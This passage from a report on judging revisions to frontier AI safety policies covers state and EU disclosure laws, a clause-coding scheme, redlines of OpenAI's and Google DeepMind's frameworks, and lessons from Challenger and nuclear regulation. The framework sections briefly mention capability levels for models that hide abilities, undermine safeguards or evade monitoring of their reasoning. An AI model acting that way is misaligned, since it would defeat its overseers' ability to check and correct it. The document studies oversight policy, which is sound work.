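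Other parts of the California Legislature's text provide material for the file. By the time it releases a new frontier model, a large developer must publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results and how far outside evaluators were involved. If it redacts a document, it must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the full version for five years. A reviewer can copy those descriptions into the list of what is not public. The law also forbids a developer from making materially false or misleading statements about how it manages catastrophic risk, unless it made them reasonably and in good faith. This ban probably covers a justification that the company knew to be untrue.

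New York's RAISE Act will impose almost the same duties as California's law from 1 January 2027. The governor signed it in December 2025 and an amended version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a law firm's client alert. The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), contains the same 30-day rule and also leaves "material" undefined. It applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Companies must describe "in detail" how they handle each topic, while California's law requires them only to describe how they approach it. Violations, including a company's breach of its own framework, carry penalties of up to $1 million for the first and $3 million for later ones. A new state office can write further rules and may consider requiring companies to send it their frameworks.

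Both state laws could still change. A presidential order directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws they consider too burdensome, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) warns that California's and New York's laws could be among those challenged.

The European Union's rules require more explanation. Under the safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), every update, however minor, must come with a version number, a date and a changelog "describing how and why" the framework changed. The company must give the EU's AI Office the unredacted text within five business days of confirming it. It must also assess its framework at least every 12 months, and sooner if, for example, a serious incident or near miss suggests that a model's risks are unacceptable.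 The assessment must record each time the company departed from its framework and why, which would make it one of the best documents an insider could add to the file.

The code is voluntary, however. Companies may show in other ways that they comply with the EU's AI Act, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The Commission has been able to enforce the Act against them since 2 August 2026.

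None of these rules requires anyone outside the company to approve a revision before it takes effect, or the company to publish the evidence behind its justification. An early version of California's bill would have required companies to undergo independent audits from 2030. According to a California Assembly analysis, lawmakers dropped the requirement to address opponents' concerns.

### Which document binds

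Some companies now have two safety documents. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework explaining how its practices meet the requirements of California's law and the EU code. OpenAI called its Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach and said that framework includes internal practices that go beyond the law. Anthropic also has a separate compliance framework, but Google apparently does not, according to the analysis *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. The analysis tentatively welcomes Google's choice and considers the separation unnecessary.

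California law requires a company to follow its "frontier AI framework" and to justify changes to it. If only the compliance document counts as that framework, the company could perhaps loosen a practice that appears only in its main policy without having to give the public a reason. Breaking that practice might not be a violation either.

The two documents can also cover different risks. OpenAI's governance framework covers harmful manipulation, although OpenAI removed persuasion from the Preparedness Framework in 2025. A reviewer should therefore write at the top of the file which document changed, which one the company uses to satisfy each law, and whether the altered clause appears in both. If the company has not made these points clear, the reviewer should add them to the list of what is not public.

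### A coding scheme for clauses

The scheme proposed here divides a policy into nine elements. The last column of the table gives an invented example of a looser rule for each.

| Element | Question to ask of both texts | Example of a looser rule |
|---|---|---|
| Scope of risks | Which dangers does the policy cover? | Cyberattacks disappear from the list |
| Threshold | How capable must a model be before the rule applies? | "Helps a novice" becomes "replaces an expert" |
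| Safeguard | What must the company then do? | Two filters become one |
| Evidence required | What must the company show, and by what tests? | A written argument replaces an experiment |
| Timing | When must the company act, and how often? | Three months become six |
| Who decides | Who approves, and who can overrule them? | The board loses its veto |
| Outside checking | Who else examines the decision? | An audit becomes optional |
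| Exceptions | When may the company do less? | A new waiver for small releases |
| Force | Is it a commitment, a goal or a recommendation? | "Will" becomes "aims to" |

For every change, the coder quotes the old and new words and picks one of four codes. *Tighter* means the company must do more under the new text, or must act sooner or in more cases. *Looser* means the opposite. *Moved* means the company has put the duty in another document and named that document. The coder then has to open it and check that the duty is there and just as strong. *Unclear* means a careful reader could not tell whether the rule became tighter or looser.

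Two people should code the texts separately, before they read any commentary. If they disagree, they should keep both codes on file with their reasons, because a disagreement often marks wording that the company could later read either way.

The codes describe only the direction of a change, so a looser clause may still be a reasonable update.

Adding up the codes would tell us very little. The total would depend on how finely the coder divided the text. For example, Google DeepMind raised its recommended security level for three kinds of misuse, which could count as one tightening or three. A total would also let a helpful glossary cancel out a weaker rule on halting development. Clauses depend on one another, so a strict safeguard achieves little if a new exception lets the company skip it. *Moved* and *unclear* have no sensible numerical value, so the total would leave out the changes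 that most need further work. Companies that knew critics were counting could also easily add a few small tightenings.

### OpenAI's revision of April 2025

OpenAI replaced its December 2023 framework on 15 April 2025, before California's law or the EU code existed. Nobody required it to explain the change, but it published its reasons and a twelve-item changelog. OpenAI wrote that stronger models would require more planning of safeguards, that more frequent releases required tests it could run at scale, and that it had learned from a year of work how to set priorities. It also wanted to share its latest thinking as more companies built frontier models.

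The table compares the main clauses.

| Element | December 2023 | April 2025 | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope: persuasion | Full risk category | Usage rules and monitoring outside the framework | Looser or moved |
| Scope: nuclear and radiological | Part of a full risk category | "Research Category", for further study | Looser |
| Scope: models that hide abilities or undermine safeguards | No category of their own | Two new Research Categories | Tighter |
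| Threshold: Critical for cyberattacks | Unknown flaws exploited "across all software projects" | The same in "many hardened real-world critical systems" | Tighter |
| Safeguard | General measures, such as restricted access | Guidelines for each threshold and a written Safeguards Report | Tighter |
| Evidence: release | Risk score of "medium" or lower after safeguards | Judgement that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk | Looser or unclear |
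| Evidence: tests | Tests on versions fine-tuned for misuse | Fine-tuning as an example, for models with public weights | Looser |
| Timing | Tests throughout training, including whenever effective compute more than doubles | Tests before release, and earlier if forecasts justify them | Looser |
| Who decides | Leadership, with documents sent to the board unprompted | Leadership, with reports to the board if it requires them | Looser |
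| Outside checking | Independent audits of test results | Outside testing if OpenAI thinks it warranted and feasible | Looser |
| Exceptions | None for rivals' releases | Possible adjustment after a rival's high-risk release | Looser |

Most of the criticism was about persuasion. OpenAI said that the framework now covers only *severe harm*, meaning harm that kills or gravely injures thousands of people or costs hundreds of billions of dollars, and that persuasion does not fit its criteria. Goldman and Kahn collected reactions within a day. Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, called the change a mistake because language models were becoming so persuasive. An unnamed safety researcher outside OpenAI thought it reasonable to rely on the terms of service, partly because persuasion is hard to test before release.

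One careful coder could mark this *moved*, because OpenAI said it would now handle persuasion through its published rules for model behaviour, its ban on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and its investigations of misuse. Another could mark it *looser*, because the old framework barred the release of any model that still scored "high" on persuasion after safeguards, and OpenAI named no replacement for that limit. The best entry probably uses both codes, *moved* for misuse monitoring and *looser* for the release limit.

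Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, noticed a less visible change. He objected that OpenAI no longer had to test fine-tuned models, which are finished models given extra training for a particular job. He wrote that the company was "quietly reducing" its commitments, though he was glad overall that it had updated the framework.

The texts support his claim. In 2023 OpenAI said it would test "fine-tuned versions designed for the particular misuse vector" as well as the base model. In the 2025 text, it says that testing should match the access an attacker is likely to have, "e.g. doing finetuning if the weights will be released". The word "quietly" is also fair, because the changelog does not list the dropped requirement. The nearest item is "more detail on our capability elicitation approach" (elicitation means drawing out a model's full ability).

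*Looser* is the better code for this change, because the old text named a specific test for every model and the new text leaves the choice to OpenAI. *Unclear* is also arguable, because OpenAI still promises to approximate the full capability that an attacker could extract, using a version of the model that almost never refuses on safety grounds. Someone who can reach a model only through OpenAI's own service, without fine-tuning access, also cannot retrain it, although a thief who stole the weights could.

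The change to OpenAI's release rule looks smaller in the policy texts than it did in the news. Goldman and Kahn reported that OpenAI would now consider releasing "high risk" models, after previously ruling out anything above "medium". But the old limit applied to the risk that remained after safeguards, so OpenAI could already release a model with dangerous abilities if its safeguards brought the score down to "medium".

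OpenAI did change how it decides whether the safeguards are good enough. Previously, it would rerun the same tests on the protected model and require a score of "medium" or below. OpenAI now calls that approach "flawed" and assesses each safeguard separately. A coder who values a fixed limit would mark this change *looser*, while one who agrees that the old test measured the wrong thing would mark it *unclear*.

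The clause about rivals' releases loosens the policy, since the old framework had nothing like it. Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of OpenAI, told Goldman and Kahn that the company was signalling that none of its safety promises were "carved in stone". The clause allows OpenAI to adjust the safeguards it requires, under published conditions that include staying more protective than the rival and sharing information to prove it. That is narrower than Goldman and Kahn's report that OpenAI would consider releasing even a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one.

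Another part of the framework, which those conditions do not cover, lists "baseline risk from other deployments" among the factors that OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group weighs whenever it decides whether safeguards are sufficient. That part does not require OpenAI to tell the public. A reviewer who coded only the clause that made headlines would miss that rivals' conduct could also influence ordinary release decisions.

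Reading from the old text to the new also reveals a gap in the biological threshold. In 2023, a model that enabled an expert to develop any new kind of biological threat counted as "high". In the 2025 version, High covers help for novices with known threats, and Critical covers help for experts with "highly dangerous" new ones. A model that helped experts develop a new but milder threat would reach neither level on that ground alone. The practical effect may be small, because such a model would probably help novices too. OpenAI also tightened the High threshold in one respect, by measuring a model's help against the tools available in 2021, so the standard will not loosen as ordinary tools improve.

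OpenAI's changelog lists the removal of persuasion, the demotion of nuclear risks and a lower priority for safety drills, which the old framework had recommended at least yearly. It does not list the end of the compute trigger, the audits or the documents provided to the board without a request. OpenAI described the list as "key changes", so it did not claim the list was complete, but all three omissions concern checks on the company itself.

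### Google DeepMind's revision of April 2026

Version 3.1 drew much less attention, and most of its important changes tighten the policy. The table compares version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) with version 3.1 (2026).

| Element | Version 3.0 | Version 3.1 | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | One level, for "severe" harm | An earlier level for "significant" harm as well | Tighter |
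| Threshold: models that could evade basic oversight | "Illustrative only" | Tracked level with periodic risk assessments | Tighter |
| Threshold: models that could evade monitoring of their reasoning | Illustrative level, with research under way | No such level | Looser or unclear |
| Safeguard: security for misuse thresholds | Level 2 | Level 2+ | Tighter |
| Evidence: new version of an existing model | Fresh assessment after a material gain in ability | Fresh assessment only if the gain could also undermine the case for accepting the risk | Looser or unclear |
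| Timing: the framework itself | "Updated" at least yearly | "Reviewed" at least yearly | Looser |
| Exceptions | None for small trials | No full assessment needed for some low-risk releases | Looser |
| Scope: use inside Google | "Large scale" deployments | "High-risk" deployments | Unclear |
| Force: conditions for accepting risk | Given "for example" | Given without "for example" | Tighter |

The Tracked Capability Levels make Google act earlier. Under version 3.0, Google did not have to show that a model's misuse risks were acceptable until the model could contribute to severe harm. Now a model that could help cause a smaller but still significant attack goes through a similar, lighter process. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* calls this good practice but criticizes Google for not explaining where "significant" ends and "severe" begins.

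Security Level 2+ starts from the second level of the research institute RAND's scale for protecting model weights and adds defences against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups. Google DeepMind "recommends" a level for each threshold and says that the extra measures "may include" background checks and dedicated teams for insider risk. This is weaker than the analysis reports when it says that Google "commits to a higher security standard". As in version 3.0, Google DeepMind can still accept a model's risk with less security if it judges the protection adequate, for example because competitors protect similar models no better. The recommended security is therefore stricter, but no more binding than before.

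Coders could easily disagree about misalignment, the risk that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. Version 3.0 described two levels of a model's ability to evade human control, but only as illustrations. A model would reach the lower level if Google could not rule out that, without additional safeguards, it would significantly undermine human control. Version 3.1 keeps almost the same definition and attaches duties to it, including periodic risk assessments and further safeguards if Google finds the risk unacceptable. This is a clear improvement, even though Google now classifies the ability under "significant" harm, below its Critical levels.

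The higher level was for models that could evade control even while someone monitored their written reasoning. Google DeepMind had assigned no safeguard to it and said only that it was researching the problem. Version 3.1 removed the level. One coder might call this *looser*, because the policy no longer identifies the point at which its main proposed safeguard would stop working. Another might say that the policy lost no binding commitment, and that the new risk assessments would have to cover such a model anyway. It seems fairer to code the change as *unclear* and ask the company why it removed the level.

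The change to the rule on internal use is also hard to judge. "High-risk" deployments include using a model to build Google's security infrastructure or to automate AI research, so the rule now covers small but dangerous projects that it might not have covered before, though it may exclude large, routine ones. Replacing "updated" with "reviewed" loosens the wording but is sensible, since requiring changes to a policy every year could lead to unnecessary ones. "Reviewed" also matches California's wording.

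In a footnote, Google now allows itself to skip the full assessment for low-risk external releases, "e.g. to a small number of trusted testers", if the responsible internal body finds the remaining risk acceptable. Google does not name that body.

The changelog for 3.1 has six entries, and none of them lists the footnote, the missing level or the new condition for reassessing a model. The closest entry is described as "more detail" on the risk management process, the same label OpenAI used for its fine-tuning tests. Reviewers should read clauses with that label especially closely. California's law was in force by then, so if the revision was "material", Google had to publish a justification. Google said in its post that the new levels were meant to spot less extreme risks sooner, and it gave a reason for the higher security in the changelog, but neither document includes a reason for the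 looser clauses.

The new condition for reassessing models may matter most, because companies often release improved versions of models they have already assessed. Version 3.0 required a new risk assessment after a material gain in ability. Version 3.1 requires one only if Google also believes that the gain could materially undermine its reasons for accepting the risk, and it lets Google run lighter tests to help decide. However, the duty in version 3.0 ended once Google had deployed a more capable model, and version 3.1 has no such cut-off. The overall effect depends on how often Google decides that an improved version needs no new assessment, and the framework does not require it to publish those decisions.

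## Reconstructing what the decision-makers knew, wanted and faced

A redline shows which words a company changed but not why. In version 3.1 of its framework, for instance, Google DeepMind narrowed the conditions for reassessing an improved model. It may have found that most reassessments were pointless, or its release schedule may have become too tight for them. To tell such explanations apart, a reviewer has to work out what the people who approved the change knew, what they wanted and what pressures they faced. Accident investigators have a method for this that also works for policy revisions, with some adjustments. Its main weakness is that almost any decision looks sensible from the point of view of the people who made it.

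### Local rationality

Investigators start from the working assumption that people's actions made sense to them at the time, given their goals, their knowledge and the pressures on them. This assumption, called *local rationality*, builds on the economist Herbert Simon's idea of *bounded rationality*. Simon argued in 1957 that the human mind's capacity is very small compared with the problems it has to solve. People can't gather every relevant fact or compare every option, so they rely on simplified methods that usually work well enough.

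*Behind Human Error* (Woods, Johannesen and colleagues, 1994) applies Simon's principle to accidents, arguing that behaviour can be "rational, though possibly erroneous" when seen from the position of the person acting. One example is a leak inside a nuclear plant's steam generator. The leak usually sets off radiation alarms in a part of the plant that should be uncontaminated, which makes it easy to identify. If a power failure has disabled those alarms, the remaining readings also fit several other faults, and the crew takes much longer to identify the leak. An investigator who already knows about the leak could easily mistake the delay for incompetence.

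Dekker (2002) turned the principle into instructions in *The Field Guide to Human Error Investigations*, now in its third edition as *The Field Guide to Understanding 'Human Error'*. Dekker tells investigators to keep working on a puzzling action until they can see why it seemed reasonable to the person who took it. The action may still have been wrong, since local rationality is a claim about perspective (Psych Safety, *Local Rationality*).

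Dekker defends this assumption partly on the grounds that people in dangerous jobs want to keep themselves, their passengers or their patients alive. That reason applies less to people who revise AI safety policies, because they are further from the danger. If they make a mistake, most of the harm may fall on others, while their company benefits immediately from dropping a costly rule. They also usually have weeks to decide, while a pilot may have seconds. A reviewer can still begin by assuming that a change made sense to the people who made it, but it may have made sense mainly as a business decision.

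### Phrases and evidence to be careful with

Dekker warns investigators against sentences that say people "should have" done something or "failed to" do it. An airliner crashed on a golf course short of a runway in India while its automation was in "open descent" mode, which controls speed by raising or lowering the nose instead of changing engine power. The manufacturer commented that the crew should have known which mode they were in. Dekker objects that this only compares what the crew knew with what everyone learned later, and doesn't explain why the crew believed otherwise.

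In policy disputes, the same habit produces sentences such as "The board should have seen that the model was close to the threshold." A more useful version, with invented details, would be: "The board approved the change on 3 March. The testing team had finished a test on 20 February that put the model close to the threshold, but the board's papers did not mention it." This version prompts a reviewer to ask who prepared the papers and why they left the test out. The reviewer may still conclude that the board was careless, but only after answering those questions.

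Investigators can also go wrong by selecting evidence that fits what they already believe. Dekker's example is a 1995 crash near Cali, Colombia. To argue that the crew had been in a hurry, the official investigators gathered remarks from different points in the flight, such as the captain's suggestion to keep the speed up during the descent. Each remark had its own context, and Dekker thinks the similarity between them existed only in the investigators' minds. A critic could do the same with three years of interviews with a company's chief executive, and a defender could do it with the company's blog posts about safety. It helps to decide which documents to read before opening any, and to write down the evidence both for and against the favoured explanation.

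Official reports can have this problem too. Dekker compares two reports on the same crash, one by the airline and one by the aviation authority that employed the air traffic controller. The authority found that the controller had played no part in the crash, while the airline blamed the controller's language skills and inattention. In Dekker's view, each report named real contributing factors but left out others. A company's explanation of its own policy revision deserves the same caution as the airline's report, as does a response from a rival or a campaign group.

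### From accident investigation to policy revision

Dekker's method has five steps. The investigator lays out the sequence of events, divides it into episodes, and finds out what information was available in each. The fourth step, which takes the most work, is to reconstruct what people knew, wanted and paid attention to. Finally, the investigator describes what happened in general terms, so that others can compare it with different accidents.

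The version proposed below for policy revisions has separate rows for pressures and options, because a board has more freedom than a crew in mid-flight.

| Step | In an accident investigation | For a policy revision |
|---|---|---|
| Timeline | Put people's actions and changes in the system in order | When did the company adopt the old clause, first discuss changing it, and approve the new one? |
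| Information | Find out what people could see at each point | Which evaluation results were in hand, and who had read them? |
| Goals | List people's aims and where they conflicted | What was the change supposed to achieve, for safety and for the business? |
| Resources and pressures | Compare the demands on people with the time and help they had | Which releases were planned, what had rivals just done, and what did the old clause cost in staff time and delay? |
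| Options | Work out which alternatives people thought they had | Did anyone propose keeping the clause or changing less of it, and why did the others say no? |

Accident investigators rely partly on knowing the outcome when they choose which events to include in a timeline. A reviewer working on the decision date doesn't know the outcome, which removes a source of bias but makes it harder to decide what matters. Dekker accepts that any starting point is somewhat arbitrary and asks investigators to state and explain their choice. For a policy revision, a sensible starting point is the day the company adopted the old clause, because the reviewer can compare the reasons the company gave then with those it gives now.

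**Information.** Dekker distinguishes between data that were physically available and data that people could realistically have noticed. A crew busy with something else may miss a reading displayed in the cockpit, and a worrying test result may stay in an evaluation team's files without reaching the directors. Because "the company knew" could mean that only one engineer knew, the reviewer should record who had each result and when.

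Dekker says safety is never an organisation's only goal, because if it were, the organisation would have no reason to exist. Sometimes one kind of safety also conflicts with another. When Anthropic restricted access to its unredacted Risk Reports in July 2026, it protected sensitive information but reduced the number of employees who could check the full reasoning. A reviewer who listed only "safety" and "profit" as goals would miss this conflict.

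How an organisation has treated people can show which goal it usually puts first when goals conflict. Dekker describes an airline that fired a pilot for refusing to fly through an ice storm in 1996. A jury later awarded the pilot $10 million, but colleagues facing the same choice would also have remembered the firing. At an AI company, it would be useful to know what happened to the last person who delayed a release.

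**Resources and pressures.** Dekker calls the people in direct contact with the danger the *sharp end*, and the organisations that set their budgets and schedules the *blunt end*. Executives at AI companies are mostly at the blunt end. They may feel pressure from a release date they chose themselves, which is a weaker excuse than a rival's unexpected launch. The reviewer should note who could have relieved each pressure.

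People under pressure often take the first solution that is good enough, which Herbert Simon called *satisficing*. A company may therefore have loosened a clause more than its own reasons required. For example, when Anthropic moved its full round of tests from every three months to every six, it could have kept a short test every three months and moved only the longer ones. A reviewer would learn more from finding out whether anyone suggested this option, and how the others replied, than from the published reason.

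Dekker also wants investigators to leave a trail from the evidence to the interpretation so that others can check it. For a policy revision, the simplest way is to mark every entry as documented, inferred or unknown. An outsider's version will have many unknowns, but on the decision date the people who know the answers can still be asked. In the *Epilogue* to the third edition of the handbook, Dekker discusses how far a reconstruction can go when the people involved have died.

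### The Challenger launch decision

The sociologist Diane Vaughan spent almost ten years reconstructing NASA's decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger and published the result as a book in 1996. *Theorizing disaster* (Vaughan, 2004) describes how she reached her conclusions and the mistakes she made along the way.

Challenger broke up 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of its booster rockets because two rubber-like rings, called O-rings, failed to seal it. The boosters had joints because NASA had them built in segments, which was cheaper than building them in one piece and also avoided some dangers, such as transporting a single huge tube filled with rocket fuel. On the night before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, argued in a teleconference that the predicted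 cold could stop the O-rings from working. According to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, the engineers didn't have enough data to persuade NASA's managers.

After investigating for about three months, the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident concluded that managers at NASA and Thiokol had first failed to recognise the problem with the joint, then failed to fix it, and finally treated it as an acceptable risk. *Power to Explore*, a history of NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, summarises this as a finding that the managers "had known (or should have known)" about the hazard. Only the first of those accusations is about what the managers actually knew.

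Vaughan initially accepted the Commission's account. She was looking for a case of organisational misconduct, and NASA seemed to have broken its own rules to stay on schedule. To check, she compared the three most controversial apparent violations with NASA's written procedures. In the thirteenth month of the project, she found that all three actions had complied with the rules. She dropped her hypothesis and went back through the history of the boosters from 1977, using a National Archives collection of more than 122,000 pages.

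One supposed violation concerned waivers. In July 1985, after hot gas damaged a backup seal on an earlier flight, NASA placed a "launch constraint" on later flights. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident reported that Lawrence Mulloy, the booster project manager, regularly waived it. Its members were angry because they took "waive" to mean "ignore". Vaughan found that at NASA a launch constraint required an extra review but did not by itself stop a flight. A waiver was the signed document that allowed an exception once engineers had completed that review.

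She found a similar explanation for the phrase "acceptable risk", which appeared on engineering charts for the boosters. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the Commission, compared NASA's reasoning to Russian roulette. But the same phrase appeared on charts for other parts of the shuttle. Before the shuttle first flew, NASA had adopted a procedure that required engineers to decide whether any risk left after all precautions was acceptable. Even the "catastrophe" that the Thiokol engineer Roger Boisjoly warned of in a 1985 memo was an official category for the consequences of a failure, and more than 700 of the shuttle's parts were in it.

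NASA came to accept the damage through a sequence that it repeated from launch to launch. After a flight, engineers found that hot gas had eroded an O-ring and treated this as a possible sign of danger. They analysed the damage, decided that the joint could tolerate it, and recorded it as an acceptable risk. The first such decision set a numerical limit, and when the next mission succeeded, that limit became a precedent. Over the years, engineers and managers accepted more and more erosion. Vaughan called this the *normalization of deviance*, because people came to regard departures from the original expectations as normal.

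Vaughan explains in a later chapter, *System Effects*, that the warnings were much less clear when they arrived than they look in a list. A flight with damage was often followed by one with less damage or none, so the engineers seemed to have fixed the problem. Some damage had unusual causes that they did not expect to recur. When damage became frequent, it seemed to show that the joint was behaving as predicted.

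Money and time also influenced what people worried about. NASA's budget had shrunk, and its leaders had sped up the launch schedule to secure future funding. A manager on the booster project told Vaughan that he spent far more time each day on the parachutes than on the joints, because a parachute failure would sink an expensive booster, while damaged O-rings had no serious economic consequences.

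NASA had a review process meant to catch mistakes. At the lowest of its four levels, engineers argued for whole days over thick packages of charts. By the time the case reached the top, it had shrunk to two pages and ten minutes and no longer included the contradictory data. The senior reviewers knew about the damage but depended on the engineers below them to say how serious it was.

Vaughan concluded that the same process had produced the decision on the last night, when the new anomaly was unprecedented cold. She saw the launch as a mistake people made by conforming to NASA's rules and culture, not as misconduct. She also thought that hindsight and the short deadline had distorted the Commission's evidence. Of the 15 working engineers on the teleconference, the Commission heard only the seven who had opposed the launch.

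Seventeen years after Challenger, NASA lost the shuttle Columbia after a piece of insulating foam struck it during launch. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (CAIB), which had Vaughan on its staff, found that foam losses had violated the design requirements but that managers had come to accept them as a maintenance issue. This second case of the same pattern makes it less likely that Vaughan had been too generous to the people she interviewed about Challenger, though the two investigations were not fully independent because she worked on both.

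### If everything makes sense, what can anyone criticise?

Vaughan sent her manuscript to the people she had interviewed. Most had only minor factual corrections, but Boisjoly, who had argued hardest against the launch, was angry and told her, "You make us sound like puppets." If culture, budgets and procedures explain everything people did, it is hard to see how anyone could have chosen differently, even though Boisjoly had tried to.

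Dekker's instructions make the problem worse. An investigator who keeps working on an action until it makes sense will never report that it made no sense. An investigator who treated policy revisions this way would find every change understandable, and so couldn't tell a reasonable update from erosion. A company could even use the method for public relations, by publishing a sympathetic account of the pressures it was under.

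The objection is not entirely fair, because a careful reconstruction can still expose wrongdoing. Vaughan was looking for broken rules, and if NASA had broken them, she would probably have found evidence of it in the documents. A reviewer might similarly find that a company cited test results it did not yet have, or that it kept an objection from its board. Sympathy for the people involved would not change such facts.

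But the objection remains strong when everyone told the truth and followed the rules, which is how the risk grew at NASA. *Drift* is a series of small changes, each acceptable compared with the one before, that together move far from the original standard. An investigator who examines the changes one at a time will explain each of them and may never notice how far the organisation has moved.

### Two models of drift

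In 1997, the Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen described an organisation as moving within a space with three boundaries. The organisation loses so much money that it fails if it crosses the first, its staff have more work than they can manage if it crosses the second, and it has an accident if it crosses the third. Managers cut costs to stay away from the first boundary, and staff find easier ways to do things to stay away from the second. Both responses tend to move the organisation towards an accident.

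People feel the first two boundaries every day, but they usually can't see the third. Layers of protection can also hide it, because weakening one layer has no visible effect while the others hold. Rasmussen argued that accidents such as those at Bhopal and Chernobyl came from this kind of migration under pressure to be efficient, rather than from a coincidence of unrelated errors. He thought making the boundary visible would do more good than telling people to be careful.

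Similarly, an AI company can measure the revenue it loses by delaying a release and the hours its staff spend on evaluations, but nobody can measure exactly how much risk a looser threshold adds. If the company also has filters, monitoring and security, it may loosen any one of them without noticing a difference.

Scott Snook, a US Army officer and organisational researcher, developed a related model from a 1994 accident in which two American fighter jets shot down two American helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people aboard. According to *Friendly Fire* (2000), planners had written rules for situations in which every unit depended on the others. On ordinary days the units had little to do with one another, so the rules seemed excessive, and each unit adapted them to its own work. Snook called this slow separation of practice from written procedure *practical drift*. It did no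 obvious harm until the units suddenly depended on one another and each assumed that the others were still following the original rules.

In Snook's case, the written rules stayed the same while practice changed, so an inspector with a copy of the rules could in principle have found the gap. When a company revises its safety policy, the written rules change too, so an auditor who checks the company against its current policy could report full compliance after every revision, however much weaker the policy has become. Dekker similarly argues that an outsider who remembers the old norm sees negligence where insiders see compliance with the norm everyone now follows.

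### Is drift visible only afterwards?

Defenders of a company can reply that critics also recognise drift only in hindsight. After an accident, anyone can pick out the decisions that led to it. Organisations that repeatedly relaxed a rule, and were right to each time because it had been too strict, are rarely written about. NASA's engineers had reasons for accepting each risk, and the mixed signals they received did not look like a trend. Calling a series of changes "drift" could therefore amount to saying, in hindsight, that people should have known where the changes were leading.

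This reply is right about many claims of drift, especially when the critic chose the starting point after seeing the result. It is less convincing when someone could have measured the distance at the time. Dekker says that people at NASA felt reassured because the joint had two O-rings, so one could fail safely. But the Commission noted that NASA had classed the O-rings as "Criticality 1" since December 1982, meaning that a failure could destroy the shuttle and that there was no backup. Someone who compared each new acceptance with that classification, rather than with the damage on earlier flights, would have had a reason to object years before the accident.

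A reviewer can make the same kind of comparison for a safety policy by choosing an early version as a *fixed baseline* and comparing every later version with it. This doesn't require knowing how things will turn out, so it avoids the hindsight problem. The reviewer only has to say how much the policy has changed and whether the company has justified the whole change or just the latest part.

Suppose a company's first policy requires stronger safeguards ten months before the company expects a model to gain a dangerous ability. The company then revises the policy five times, and each revision cuts the remaining lead time by 10%.

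| Version | Lead time | Lost since the previous version | Lost since the first version |
|---|---|---|---|
| First policy | 10.0 months | – | – |
| Revision 1 | 9.0 months | 10% | 10% |
| Revision 2 | 8.1 months | 10% | 19% |
| Revision 3 | 7.3 months | 10% | 27% |
| Revision 4 | 6.6 months | 10% | 34% |
| Revision 5 | 5.9 months | 10% | 41% |

Each revision cuts the lead time by 10%, so after five revisions 59% of the original lead time remains (0.9^5 ≈ 0.59). A reviewer who compares only neighbouring versions sees a 10% cut every time, and the cuts get smaller in absolute terms, from a month at the first revision to about 20 days at the fifth. If the reviewer had decided at the start to ask for a full justification once a quarter of the original lead time was gone, they would have asked for it at the third revision.

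Real policies rarely contain numbers as convenient as these, so the comparison usually has to go clause by clause, using the same codes as an ordinary redline. It can still show changes that the redline misses. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI dropped its rule that growth in effective compute triggers new tests. Unless OpenAI restores the rule in its planned rewrite, comparing the rewrite with the 2023 text will show the deletion, which a redline against the 2025 text would miss.

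The reviewer should choose the baseline before looking at the results. Otherwise, a critic could pick the strictest version ever published, or a company could pick the loosest. The first published version is the obvious choice, but for a clause the company added later, the baseline is the version where that clause first appeared. For Google DeepMind's Tracked Capability Levels, that would be version 3.1.

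An early policy may also have been wrong, since companies wrote their first versions with little experience, and moving far from a bad rule can be an improvement. So the baseline, like the reconstruction, can't settle whether a revision is erosion. A reviewer needs the reconstruction to understand why the company made its latest change, and the baseline to see what that change adds to the earlier ones. For example, if Anthropic lengthened its six-month testing interval to eight months, it would have to explain why eight months was better than the original three, not just point out that the interval had grown by only two months.

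## How other industries review safety changes before they take effect

Comparing a policy with a fixed baseline shows how much it has changed, but a reviewer must still decide how much justification each change needs. Nuclear operators, chemical manufacturers and medical device makers have faced this question for decades, because they must assess many safety changes in writing before making them. Courts face a related problem when they judge old decisions by what people knew at the time.

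These fields have advantages that AI lacks. A nuclear operator starts from a licence that describes the plant in detail, has records of how often equipment fails, and answers to a regulator that can refuse a change. Frontier safety policies have vague baselines, and experts disagree about the size of the risks. The parts of these rules that depend least on numbers are therefore the easiest to apply to AI.

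### Eight tests for changing a nuclear plant

A US rule from 1962, 10 CFR 50.59, lets a nuclear operator change its plant or procedures without permission unless the change meets any of eight criteria. If it does, the operator must first get a licence amendment from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The baseline for judging a change is the plant's safety analysis report, which describes how the plant works and which accidents the operator has analysed. The table paraphrases the criteria from *Changes, tests, and experiments* in the eCFR, the US government's online edition of its regulations.

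| Subject | The operator needs approval if the change would cause |
|---|---|
| Accidents already analysed | More than a minimal increase in their frequency |
| | More than a minimal increase in their consequences |
| Malfunctions of safety equipment already analysed | More than a minimal increase in their likelihood |
| | More than a minimal increase in their consequences |
| New accidents | A possible accident of a different type |
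| New malfunctions | A possible malfunction with a different result |
| Barriers that contain radioactive material | A breach of, or alteration to, a design limit |
| Methods of evaluation | A departure from the method behind the safety analysis |

The operator also needs an amendment if the change affects the technical specifications, which are operating limits written into the licence. Otherwise it can make the change, but it must explain in a written evaluation why none of the criteria applies. It keeps records of changes to the plant until the licence ends and sends the NRC a summary at least every two years.

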